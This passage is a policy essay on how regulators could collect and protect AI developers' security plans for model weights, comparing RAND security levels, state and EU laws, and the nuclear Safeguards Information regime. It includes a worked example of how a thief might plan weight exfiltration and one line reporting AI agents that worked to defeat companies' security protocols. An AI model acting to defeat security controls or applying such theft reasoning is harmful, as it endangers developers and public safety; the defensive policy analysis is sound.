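In 2024 RAND considered level 5 not yet possible, and expected that companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach it. It also warned that the lists are benchmarks and should not serve as a standard. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought that the level 3 measures would stop anybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An inspector could therefore check a company against the lower levels with little more than a list. A list would be much less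 useful for the top levels, where she would want to see the network's layout and the results of real attempts to break in.

The report is now more than two years old, but nobody has replaced it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is turning the top level into a specification. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that companies must start years in advance, such as special buildings and chips, so that labs could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

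RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's own scale to cover the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. It renames the 2024 levels "weight security levels" and adds a parallel set for techniques. A company could sensibly aim for level 4 with its weights and level 2 with its techniques.

This extension would make a security plan more sensitive. Unlike weights, which are stored on servers, techniques are also found in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, so the main defence is to divide the knowledge so that very few people have all of it. A foreign recruiter who read a plan that described this division properly would know which people to approach.

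### What the regulator would want to see

The contents of a plan fall roughly into five kinds, which the table lists from least to most useful to a thief.

| Part of the plan | What a thief gains | What the regulator could keep instead of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| General commitments, such as a promise to defend against organised crime | Almost nothing | Nothing needed, because a copy does no harm |
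| Lists of controls, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights | Knowledge of which attacks to skip | The list without product names and settings |
| Network and site layouts | The location of the weights and of everything that stands in the way | An inspector's note that the site matches the drawings |
| Weaknesses awaiting repair | A way in, until the company closes it | How many there are, how serious they are and how long each has waited |
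| Results of break-in tests | A complete route to the weights that somebody has already tried | The testers' target, whether they reached it and the date of the repair |

General commitments are so alike that METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could publish a template for them, with example security wording and blanks for the company to fill in. METR said it did not think the template reduced risk to an acceptable level. A regulator that received only such text would have no secrets to leak, but it could not tell a well-defended company from one that had copied the template.

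The regulator also can't ask for only one sensitive part of the plan. RAND points out that strong defences against hackers don't make up for weak ones against burglars or bribery, and that a forgotten second copy of the weights defeats the protections on the first. The regulator has to examine every route to the weights before it can conclude that they are safe. A serious inspection will therefore tend to gather in one place the facts a thief would most want.

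### How harmless items combine

Suppose that a developer's plan contains these four lines:

- The weights of our main model fill two terabytes, and we keep them at two sites.
- Fifty researchers can run their own code on the servers that hold the weights. Each of them may send out one gigabyte of results a month.
- When a model finishes training, we carry a copy to the second site on encrypted drives.
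- The head of infrastructure and the head of security must both approve every copy.

The quota and the fifty accounts come from an example in RAND's recommendations, and a company might well boast about them. None of the details looks like an admission of weakness.

A thief could work out from the first two lines that bribing researchers is a waste of money. Suppose each weight takes up 16 bits. The thief can usually round the weights to four bits each and still have a model that works fairly well, so two terabytes shrink to 500 gigabytes. One bribed researcher, sending out a gigabyte a month, would need almost 42 years to deliver them. All fifty researchers working together would need ten months, and one of them would probably reveal the theft.

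The third line is more useful to a thief, because the drives hold the whole model. He can also use it to estimate roughly when they travel, since companies usually announce a model a few months after they finish training it. The fourth line names two jobs, and he can find out online who holds them. The drives are encrypted, so he still needs a key, but in one evening he has learned where to focus his efforts for the next year.

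US classification rules account for this effect. They let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the items do not reveal separately and that itself qualifies for classification. A regulator could apply the same idea more simply by leaving the third line out of its files. The remaining lines show mainly that stealing the model over the network would be slow, which the company has good reason to publicize.

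The regulator can still check all four. An inspector could ask an employee to send out two gigabytes and see whether the system stops the transfer. She could check the record of past copies to see whether each had two approvals, and she could read the procedure for the drives at the company's office without taking it away.

Without a copy, the regulator can't compare this year's plan with last year's, and after a theft the company might improve its plan and claim the changes had been there all along. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, would solve the second problem. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can recover the text from the string. The regulator would store the string, and the company would be legally required to keep the plan. In a later dispute, the regulator could check that the company's document was the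 original.

The government could also have an independent auditor read the plan, so that it doesn't have to hold the plan itself. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California passed two laws on independent checking of AI companies in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime. A popular auditor would end up with the plans of several competing labs, and a foreign intelligence service could steal them from the auditor instead of the government.

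### What developers already file

The United States has tried a federal version of such a filing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training the largest models. The reports were to cover who possessed the weights, which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and the results of certain safety tests. The department used the Defense Production Act to compel companies to answer, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It never completed the rule, and President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

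Under the Defense Production Act, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose what it filed unless the president determines that withholding it would be against the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison. Under the order, companies were asked to describe their protective measures, which is more than a summary, but the level of detail depended on the department's questions. The rescission ended the duty to report but did not require officials to destroy the answers they already had.

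California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on publication. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased weights. It may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The state does not automatically get a copy of that text, so by default it sees only the published version, as the public does.

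Developers also send the California Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's public records law does not apply to these documents. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and to the developer's cybersecurity. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and only kept it, the developer would not have to tell California under this provision. If Congress passed the federal FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report the access itself.

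*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report says California still has choices to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be. On security, the state has so far relied more on trust than on verification, but it may soon ask companies for more. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued in September, cites AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. On November 18, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

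New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As first drafted, it would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's unredacted plan. Hattingh (2025) noted in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that California's bill lacked this power, unlike those in New York, Michigan and Illinois. The governor then agreed on amendments that largely follow California's text, including its approach to redactions and confidential reports, so for now the public framework is again a summary. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, so it could demand more detail later.

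Hattingh worries that companies will redact too much, because almost anything can be a trade secret and the drafts gave the state no procedure for contesting a redaction. He would forbid trade-secret redactions where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and let the attorney general challenge doubtful claims. This would make more information about safety testing public but reveal little more of the security plans, since companies could still redact text on grounds of public safety or national security, and would usually be right to do so for site layouts.

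The European Union asks for the most. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply, though Meta refused in 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to state which attackers its defences should stop and to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework.

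Before a model goes on sale in Europe, the signatory also sends the office a report that describes its security measures in detail, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. The public gets at most a summary, which leaves out anything that would weaken the defences if disclosed. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights, within five days.

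Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including these documents. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The duty to delete is the most useful part, because a file can't leak from an authority that has destroyed it. But outsiders can't easily enforce this duty, since only the authority knows when it has stopped needing a document.

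Oddly, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to describe their defences in detail to the EU's AI Office, though no American regulator has a standing right to the same description. The NSA or CAISI may have seen more under voluntary arrangements, but a company can decline those. The code lets signatories redact a model report where national security law requires it. An American lab that had built a defence on a classified warning from the NSA would have to leave that part out, and the AI Office would see an unexplained gap.

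A promise of confidentiality is also hard to take back. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. If the government disclosed data that Monsanto had filed under a promise of secrecy, the disclosure could be a taking that required compensation. This protection did not cover data that Monsanto filed when no promise applied.

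Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, discusses a lawsuit in which xAI used the same doctrine to challenge a California law on training data. He thinks such claims are weak for high-level summaries and stronger for specific details. Security plans consist largely of specific details. A regulator that might want to publish some of those details, for instance after a theft, should say so before it collects the first plan.

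### What RAND's compliance models would collect

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health care. It draws on them to outline three ways to make AI developers meet security standards, and a fourth that relies on cooperation. The descriptions are detailed enough to compare how many secrets each approach would gather, though the study did not set out to do so.

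The strictest model, SAFE-AI, is close to a licensing regime. An expanded CAISI would regulate developers by how much computing power they use in training. Those in the top tier, above 10^26 operations, would write a plan to withstand attacks by states. They would also submit the results of regular vulnerability scans, quarterly reports that included how quickly they detect and respond to intrusions, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. NSA or CISA teams could test the defences and give the regulator their findings. Whistleblowers would report what the company had left out. Within a year the regulator would hold, for every leading lab, all five kinds of material in the earlier table.

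The regulator would also publish some of this information. An annual report would describe common security gaps without naming labs, which works well with thousands of chemical plants. With only half a dozen frontier developers, an informed reader could probably guess which labs had which gaps. The regulator could also publicly name companies that failed to comply and describe their violations. This would put pressure on those companies, but thieves could use the information to choose which lab to try first, unless the regulator waited until the company had fixed the problem.

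The second model, SecureAI, would cover only developers that sell to the federal government. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. A developer would hire an accredited assessor to test its systems, then send a security plan and supporting documents to the programme office. The office would hold plans from fewer companies than under SAFE-AI, but the assessors would also hold copies. If a developer failed to fix a weakness, the office could alert every agency that used its models, so the most people would know about the weakness while it was still unfixed.

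In the third model, an industry body would certify companies that chose to join. The government would hold almost no security information, and there would be no federal file to request under FOIA. But people from the leading developers would sit on the body's committees, including the one that reviews audit results, so competitors might see a lab's weaknesses. A careful design would let only independent staff see the audits, but without legal power to punish leaks, the body might still have trouble persuading companies to be frank.

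Under voluntary cooperation, the fourth approach, the government would collect only what companies offered. It could still end up with sensitive files, because one of the proposed services is break-in testing by government teams, who would know how they got in.

Mitch and colleagues score the four approaches on the security they achieve, the likelihood that companies comply and the burden on industry. SAFE-AI does best on the first two. They do not score the danger of collecting every lab's plan in one office, which would count most heavily against SAFE-AI. SAFE-AI would probably still rank first, because an uninspected lab can be badly defended for years without anyone outside knowing. But its advantage would be smaller than the scores suggest and would depend on how much information the regulator kept after each inspection.

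### Does publishing a plan make the weights safer?

An old argument for publishing a security design is that designers who rely on secrecy tend to miss their own mistakes, and outsiders who can read the design will find some of them. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. RAND's report makes the related point that one lab security team's peculiar view of the threat can have consequences far beyond its own company.

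The SL5 draft is an example of this approach. It states that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that the makers of commercial AI chips don't try to defend them against physical attacks. Publishing this helps defenders more than thieves, although a thief could take it as a hint. The states that level 5 is meant to stop have almost certainly noticed already, whereas the labs have to press chip makers for changes years in advance and may not know what to ask for.

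Some evidence from ordinary software supports both sides. A 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues found that making a flaw public made its maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. An earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that when a company repaired a secret flaw, attacks exploiting it spiked, presumably because the repair showed attackers where to look. Both studies are about products with many users, who benefit from repairs and can press the maker for them. A lab's data centre has one owner. If the lab published the floor plan, few honest readers could find a mistake in it, and only the lab could make improvements.

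The law professor Peter Swire argued in 2004 that secrecy helps a defender most when attackers get few attempts and learn little from each. Attacks on a lab only partly fit this description. A state can probe the public side of a network for years, so a lab should assume the state will work out the general design. A burglary or an attempt to recruit an employee is much harder to repeat after it fails. The thief also needs to succeed only once, because the lab cannot get the copied weights back.

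Labs can also get much of the benefit of outside criticism without publishing. At level 3, RAND recommends that a company hire an elite outside team and give it the system's design, its code and an employee's login. The team then looks for flaws with more information than most thieves would have. But the company picks and pays the team, and may prefer one that shares its assumptions. A regulator could choose the testers instead.

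The best division is probably to publish requirements and general designs and keep secret the facts about a particular site, its staff and its unrepaired flaws. Some controls must also stay secret to work. RAND's level 3 includes decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, and recommends that most employees not know which decoys are in use. A regulator could learn that a lab has decoys, and have testers check whether they work, without receiving a list of the fake files.

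## Safeguards Information, the nuclear category

A nuclear power station's security plan shows where the alarms are, how many armed guards are on duty and how soon the police would arrive. A private company writes and keeps the plan. If a guard posted it online, the company could sack and sue him, but he would not have leaked a government secret. Congress closed this gap in 1980 by creating Safeguards Information (SGI). SGI is unclassified, but anyone who holds it has a legal duty to protect it. It is probably the best existing model for protecting AI developers' security plans.

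### Can the government classify a company's papers?

The government usually can't classify a company's own papers. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allows it only if the papers are under the government's control, and sending the regulator a copy is not enough. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and in this case the company originated the information.

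A regulator could partly solve this problem. Its inspectors' reports on a developer's defences are the government's own work, so officials could classify them. But the developer's engineers would then need clearances to read the list of faults they had to fix, and the plan itself would be no safer than before.

The main exception is Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, except data the government has deliberately released. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it falls into the category no matter who came up with it, and without an official having to mark it. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the category to parts of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that an Australian company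 had developed privately.

The courts have never settled whether the government can enforce this against the press. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together largely from open sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

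Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also order a private inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for a cipher device, and the government withdrew it after protests. But this power depends on a patent application, so it doesn't cover security details such as guard schedules, which people don't patent.

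Congress could create a Restricted Data category for AI, but it would cover the science as well as the security. A student who thought of a better way to train a model would be holding a state secret before she had told anyone. Even in nuclear law, the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* provides that the government should permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information about atomic energy, because progress depends on criticism. Safeguards Information is far narrower than Restricted Data. It covers how a company guards a reactor but not the physics, so an AI version could cover how a developer guards its weights but not machine learning itself.

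### What counts as SGI

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act directs the NRC to prohibit the unauthorised disclosure of detailed information that identifies a licensee's or licence applicant's own measures for accounting for nuclear material, guarding it, or guarding equipment vital to a plant's safety.

The NRC must also find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on national security, by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. A memo that embarrasses an operator does not qualify unless it would also help someone break in. When information does qualify, the NRC may impose only the minimum restrictions needed to protect against that danger.

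Congress deliberately limited the NRC's power to keep information secret. The NRC cannot use the Act to hide the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments, which matter to the towns along the way. Section 147 does not authorize it to withhold anything from the responsible committees of Congress. A court can review a decision that the section applies. Each time the NRC issues a new SGI rule or order, it must also send Congress a report that justifies the restriction and considers alternatives.

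Three regulations, 10 CFR 73.21 to 73.23, contain the details. The main list, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, includes the complete security plan, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, lock combinations, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. It also includes the parts of inspection reports that reveal weaknesses the company has not yet corrected. Some entries cover only features that the public cannot easily discern, which excludes a fence beside a main road.

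Some information is Safeguards Information (SGI) only for a limited time. The routes of waste shipments are public, but the schedules are SGI until ten days after the last shipment in a series.

One entry on the list, the "adversary characteristics document", is especially useful for an AI regulator. It describes in detail the attackers that a licensee must be able to defeat (its design-basis threat). A security regulator needs to send licensees this kind of document and to receive their security plans. SGI covers both, so a company can use the same locked cabinet and list of approved readers for both. The government can share a general description of attackers as SGI, but a CIA report that might expose a source would remain classified.

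### The life of one document

Suppose an engineer at a power station draws a map of the motion sensors along the fence. The map is SGI because it fits the regulation's description. Someone at the station with the authority to make that determination puts his name on it, and the engineer doesn't have to send it to Washington for a ruling.

She draws the map on a computer that is not connected to any network unauthorised people can use. Unless the computer is kept in a locked security container, she must start it from a removable disk and lock the disk away afterwards. Every page has a conspicuous marking at the top and bottom. The first page also shows who made the determination and when, and has a warning that unauthorised disclosure can lead to civil and criminal penalties.

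A colleague who wants to see the map must have a need to know, and the FBI must check his fingerprints against its criminal records. The station must also find him trustworthy and reliable, normally after looking at his employment, education and references. The rules don't require him to have a government clearance or be an American citizen.

To send the map to a contractor, the engineer puts it in two sealed envelopes and marks only the inner one. She can send it by first-class post or by a courier that tracks its parcels. She can also send it electronically if she encrypts it by an approved method. The rules on electronic transmission don't apply in an emergency, which is sensible because a guard reporting intruders may not have time to find an approved telephone.

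When the station no longer needs the map, someone has to destroy it. Shredding counts if the pieces are no more than a quarter of an inch wide and pieces from several pages are thoroughly mixed. If the sensors change and the map becomes harmless, the station can take it out of the category, but only with the NRC's approval or after consulting whoever made the original determination. The station must also check that no one could combine the map with other harmless papers to learn protected facts.

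The Code of Federal Regulations requires any person who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI to protect it. That includes former employees, consultants and, in principle, a stranger who finds a lost document. The NRC can fine any of them. The maximum fine, originally $100,000 per violation per day, has risen with inflation to well over $300,000. A wilful violation is a felony with a maximum of two years in prison, or twenty if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

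Some officials are exempt from the fingerprinting and the background check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) lists them as federal, state and local officials who plan security or respond to incidents, state employees who check compliance, members of Congress who request SGI for oversight, and certain foreign representatives. The NRC reasoned that fingerprinting them could delay urgent warnings and strain relations with other governments. The regulations also presume that police procedures protect the information well enough. This makes it easier to share SGI with a county sheriff who would have to respond to an attack, but the sheriff's office may be the least secure place it is kept.

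### Lighter handling and access for opponents

Less dangerous facilities, such as many research reactors, follow a lighter set of rules called Safeguards Information–Modified Handling. Under 10 CFR 73.23, as FindLaw reproduces it, staff can keep papers in an ordinary locked drawer and write them on a normal work computer if they protect the files with a password or encryption. Readers go through the same checks as for other SGI. *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2006), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft of the rules, stressed that the information is of the same type and that only the handling differs.

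The rules also let people who oppose a licensee seek access. Members of the public can contest a reactor licence before the NRC's judges, and a local group might argue that a plant has too few guards. Its expert can hardly make that case without seeing the plant's security plan. The expert must show that he needs the information to argue a specific point and that he has the skill to use it. The document's originator decides whether he needs to know, or the NRC's staff do if they also hold a copy. If the group disputes the decision, the presiding judge decides.

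The group may first have to ask its opponent, which is awkward. But this still lets a hostile expert examine a secret plan without making it public, and an AI regulator would have few other sources of criticism that the developer had not chosen and paid for.

### From emergency orders to a permanent rule

Before September 2001, the SGI rules applied mainly to power reactors and to companies with the most dangerous material. After the attacks, the NRC sent orders to many more licensees, including manufacturers of devices that contain radioactive material. One of these orders, dated November 25, 2003, took effect immediately.

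These orders could be issued quickly, but an order binds only those it names. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2005), the first draft of a general rule, pointed out that a company applying for a licence after the orders were issued would not be subject to them. The draft drew 25 letters from utilities, trade unions, watchdog groups, a journalists' group and others, plus 622 near-identical letters from members of the public.

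The draft also revealed a gap in the NRC's powers. The NRC could then require fingerprints only from the staff of power reactors and of companies applying to run one, so a manufacturer's employee could receive SGI without an FBI check. Congress extended the power in August 2005. The NRC rewrote its draft, republished it in October 2006 and received ten letters. It published the final rule in October 2008, and the rule took effect in February 2009, more than seven years after the attacks.

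The 2005 draft would have added information about weaknesses that a licensee had already corrected. The final rule protects information about uncorrected weaknesses and leaves corrected ones to an assessment, which takes into account whether other sites have similar systems. That is a good rule for AI software too, since a flaw that one lab has fixed may still be open at another.

Small amendments followed, but neither 73.21 nor 73.22 changed in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a larger change on June 26, 2026. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would let staff discuss SGI over commercial encrypted voice systems without asking the NRC to approve each system. They could also view SGI on a networked computer, using software that displays a document from a central server without letting the user's machine store it. The server would need the standard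 security controls for controlled unclassified information and would have to be kept in a locked security container.

The NRC had expected licensees to treat SGI much like classified information. It now considers the computer rules too strict because SGI is unclassified, the threat has changed, and the attackers that nuclear licensees must defeat are not states. Having to work on isolated computers also burdens companies that are designing security into new reactors. Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, said in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

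The change was still pending in the autumn. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave January 12, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC had completed under the president's order to reform the agency.

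### SGI and Secret information compared

The NRC wrote in 2008 that people handle Safeguards Information (SGI) more like classified information than like other sensitive papers. This is true of how they store and send it, but much less true of the rules on who decides what counts as SGI and who may read it.

| Feature | SGI | Secret information |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information it is | Anyone's, if it fits the legal description | The government's, or information produced for it |
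| Who decides | Often the licensee's own staff, under NRC rules | An official with the power to classify |
| Harm from disclosure | Theft, diversion or sabotage becomes significantly more likely | "Serious damage" to national security |
| What a reader needs | Need to know, FBI record check, finding of trustworthiness | Need to know, clearance, signed nondisclosure agreement |
| Readers who are not citizens | No general bar | Excluded, apart from limited authorisations |
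| What a company needs | Procedures that meet the regulations | A facility clearance |
| Storage | Locked security container | Approved safe or secure room |
| Computers | Isolated machine, with remote viewing proposed | System that the government has authorised for classified work |
| Post | First-class mail or a tracked courier | Registered or express mail, or an approved carrier |
| When protection ends | When the information no longer fits the description | On a date or event that the classifier sets, normally within 25 years |
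| Maximum prison term for wilful disclosure | Two years, or twenty with intent to harm the country or help another | Ten years under the main espionage statute, more for helping a foreign government |

The largest practical difference is that a company can start using SGI immediately. It needs no sponsor, and its engineers can read the company's own plan without waiting for a review of its foreign shareholders. A start-up that could never get a facility clearance could meet the lighter SGI rules with a locked drawer and encryption software.

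The drawback is weaker vetting. A criminal record check is good at finding people the police have caught, but a foreign service that plants an agent in a lab will take care to choose someone without a record.

### Would it work for AI?

An agency could not set up such a category by itself. The Atomic Energy Act expressly denies the NRC any power to restrict the spread of information beyond what a law grants, and an AI regulator would presumably be in the same position. It could write confidentiality into contracts or licences, but those bind only the parties, so they would not cover a supplier's former employee who had never signed anything. The need for legislation is a weak objection to the idea, because a licensing scheme needs a statute anyway and a section on security plans would be a small part of it. Congress created SGI itself in an act that authorised the NRC's budget.

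Even a statute might not bind everyone. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had no part in the recording. A newspaper that received a lab's security plan from a source would rely on that case. But most leaks depend on a source, and the law could still punish that person.

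A more serious difficulty is that AI developers face different attackers. The NRC is loosening its computer rules because its licensees need not defend themselves against states, but states are a frontier developer's greatest worry. If a developer protected its weights at RAND's level 5, equal to the protection for Top Secret intelligence, but kept its plan under rules meant to stop terrorists, a spy would steal the plan first. An AI category would therefore need a strict tier for the information most useful to an attacker, such as network layouts and the results of break-in tests. That tier should have stronger controls than the NRC now proposes, although remote viewing is a good idea because it stops readers from saving copies that they could then lose.

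#### A plan that changes every week

A fence stays in place for decades, but a lab may change who can access its servers several times a day. If a regulator had to approve each change, it would either prevent the lab from working or start approving changes without reading them.

The nuclear rules already allow for some kinds of change. An operator can revise its security plan without prior approval if the change does not make the plan less effective, but must report it to the NRC within two months. The rules also protect information by type, so a new version of an alarm map is SGI as soon as an engineer draws it. The marking rules would not work for AI developers, because nobody can put a name, a date and a warning on a settings file that a program rewrites every hour. An AI law should let a developer mark a whole system once, and then treat everything inside it as protected.

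The developer could also split the plan in two. A stable part would set out the defences the developer must always maintain, and the regulator would review it once a year. The other part, the current settings, would stay on the developer's own machines, where an inspector could look at them on any day.

#### Secrets in software and habits

Section 147 and the regulations under it are about physical protection. The regulations cover passwords "integral to the physical security system", but they weren't written for a program that decides which researchers can open which files. An AI statute would have to name access lists, network settings and monitoring rules. It would also have to account for many of these being code, which engineers copy, test and discuss all day. If every such file were subject to the strict rules, the engineers would find ways round them.

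So the strict tier should cover facts about a particular installation, such as the list of accounts that can bypass its login system. It should leave out the tools themselves, since the code for a common login system is not secret.

The nuclear rules were not written to cover AI agents. An agent that maintains a lab's network has to read the protected settings, but it can't be fingerprinted as a person would be. The simplest answer is to treat the agent as part of the computer system, which would let it read protected information only if it ran inside the protected environment and kept no records outside.

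Other secrets are habits that nobody has written down. For example, the person who approves copies of the weights at night might always say yes. People in AI change employers often, and an engineer who leaves for a competitor takes this knowledge with her. Former nuclear employees must still protect SGI, and a similar duty would be reasonable here if it were narrow. The engineer should be free to tell her new employer that two approvals are better than one, but she should not tell anyone that the night approver always says yes.

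#### Foreign staff

SGI has no citizenship requirement, which is one of its main attractions for AI, because a citizens-only rule would exclude many of the people who carry out the plan. But the FBI has little on record about a researcher who moved from Zurich last spring, so a clean result would show only that she has not been arrested in America.

The regulations allow the NRC to approve other ways to establish that someone is trustworthy. An AI regulator could accept police certificates from other countries, interview former employers, or rely on vetting by an allied government. These checks would be slow, and they would be useless where the foreign government is the suspected thief.

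A need-to-know rule would exclude most researchers, because they never have to see the security plan, just as a reactor physicist never has to see the guard rota. If a lab of several thousand people had sixty approved readers, it could vet them thoroughly, and its other foreign staff would be unaffected. But managers may quietly prefer citizens for the sixty jobs because their checks come back sooner. The regulator could discourage this by setting the same deadline for every check.

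#### Researchers and whistleblowers

Suppose an independent security researcher visits a lab, connects to the guest Wi-Fi and finds that it reaches a server it shouldn't. He tells the lab, waits three months and then publishes. Under a broad definition, he has "produced" protected information about an uncorrected weakness and wilfully disclosed it. Most researchers who heard about his case would stop looking for weaknesses that foreign spies would still try to find.

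The limits in section 147 would help him a little. He could argue that the restriction went beyond the minimum or that the public could easily discern the flaw, but by then he would already have had to hire a lawyer. An AI statute should exempt what people discover independently and lawfully, at least if they first give the developer a reasonable time to repair the flaw.

Employees are in a harder position, because their knowledge does come from protected papers and sharing it can get them investigated. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, wrote to the agency's chairman about the risk that a dam failure would flood the Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina, and sent copies to Congress. The agency had marked some of the underlying material for official use only, a weaker marking than SGI. Its inspector general investigated him over the release, but he was never charged.

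A lab has a stronger motive than a regulator to mark information as secret because it embarrasses the lab. Under the SGI rules, the lab's own staff would apply the label, and it could not be removed without the regulator or the person who applied it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A federal secrecy law that ignored those protections could leave these employees unsure whether they were making a protected report or committing a felony.

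### What an AI statute would need

The following clauses keep what works in SGI and change what would not transfer.

1. **Definition.** The category covers detailed, non-public facts about how a particular licensee protects its model weights, including site and network layouts, access lists, unrepaired weaknesses and the results of break-in tests. It also covers the regulator's detailed description of the attackers.
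2. **Exclusions.** It never covers research on how models work, the results of safety tests, general security commitments, or the bare fact that a theft or a violation took place.
3. **Harm.** Disclosure must make theft, sabotage or unauthorised copying significantly more likely, and the regulator must use the minimum restrictions that prevent this.
4. **Handling.** The strict tier assumes an attack by a state. A lighter tier is cheap enough for small suppliers. Developers can mark whole systems.
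5. **Readers.** Each reader needs a reason and a background check, and nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. Members of Congress and named emergency officials are exempt from the check.
6. **Expiry.** Protection for a weakness ends a fixed time after its repair, unless the regulator finds that another licensee still has the same problem. Everything else comes up for review every two years.
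7. **Outsiders.** Criminal penalties apply to people who received the information in confidence and knowingly disclosed it. Independent discovery is lawful.
8. **Whistleblowers.** An employee may take protected information to the regulator, its inspector general or the responsible committees of Congress, and an employer that punishes her for it pays a penalty. So does an employer that knowingly marks information to hide a violation.
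9. **Orders and review.** The regulator can extend the category by order in an emergency, but the order lapses after a year unless a public rule replaces it. Courts can review any marking.

The ninth clause responds to the seven years that the NRC took. Orders let the NRC act within weeks of a new threat, but also let it postpone public debate until 2005. The statute should also exempt the information from FOIA requests, as section 147 is meant to do for SGI, and specify which label prevails when two apply. During the drafting of the 2008 rule, one commenter complained that licensees who transport nuclear material would have to follow separate Transportation Department secrecy rules for the same information. The NRC replied that the rules did not conflict and that a security plan could be written to satisfy both.

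The invented developer that keeps two terabytes of weights at two sites shows how the definition would work. The developer's limit of one gigabyte a month for each researcher would stay public, because a thief who learns of it is more likely to give up. The practice of carrying a copy between the sites on encrypted drives would be protected for as long as the developer kept it up. Releasing the dates of past trips after ten days, as the nuclear rules do for fuel shipments, would be a mistake because they would help a thief predict the next trip. The names of the two managers who approve each copy would probably not qualify, because anyone can find the heads of infrastructure and security online. To keep the approvers secret, the developer would have to choose less obvious people.

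## Controlled unclassified information and where it stops

Congress has passed no law creating an equivalent of Safeguards Information for AI, so a federal regulator could not protect an AI developer's security plan as the NRC protects a nuclear security plan. The regulator would probably mark its copy as controlled unclassified information (CUI), a label that governs how federal officials store and share sensitive documents but has much less effect on anyone else.

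### How the label works

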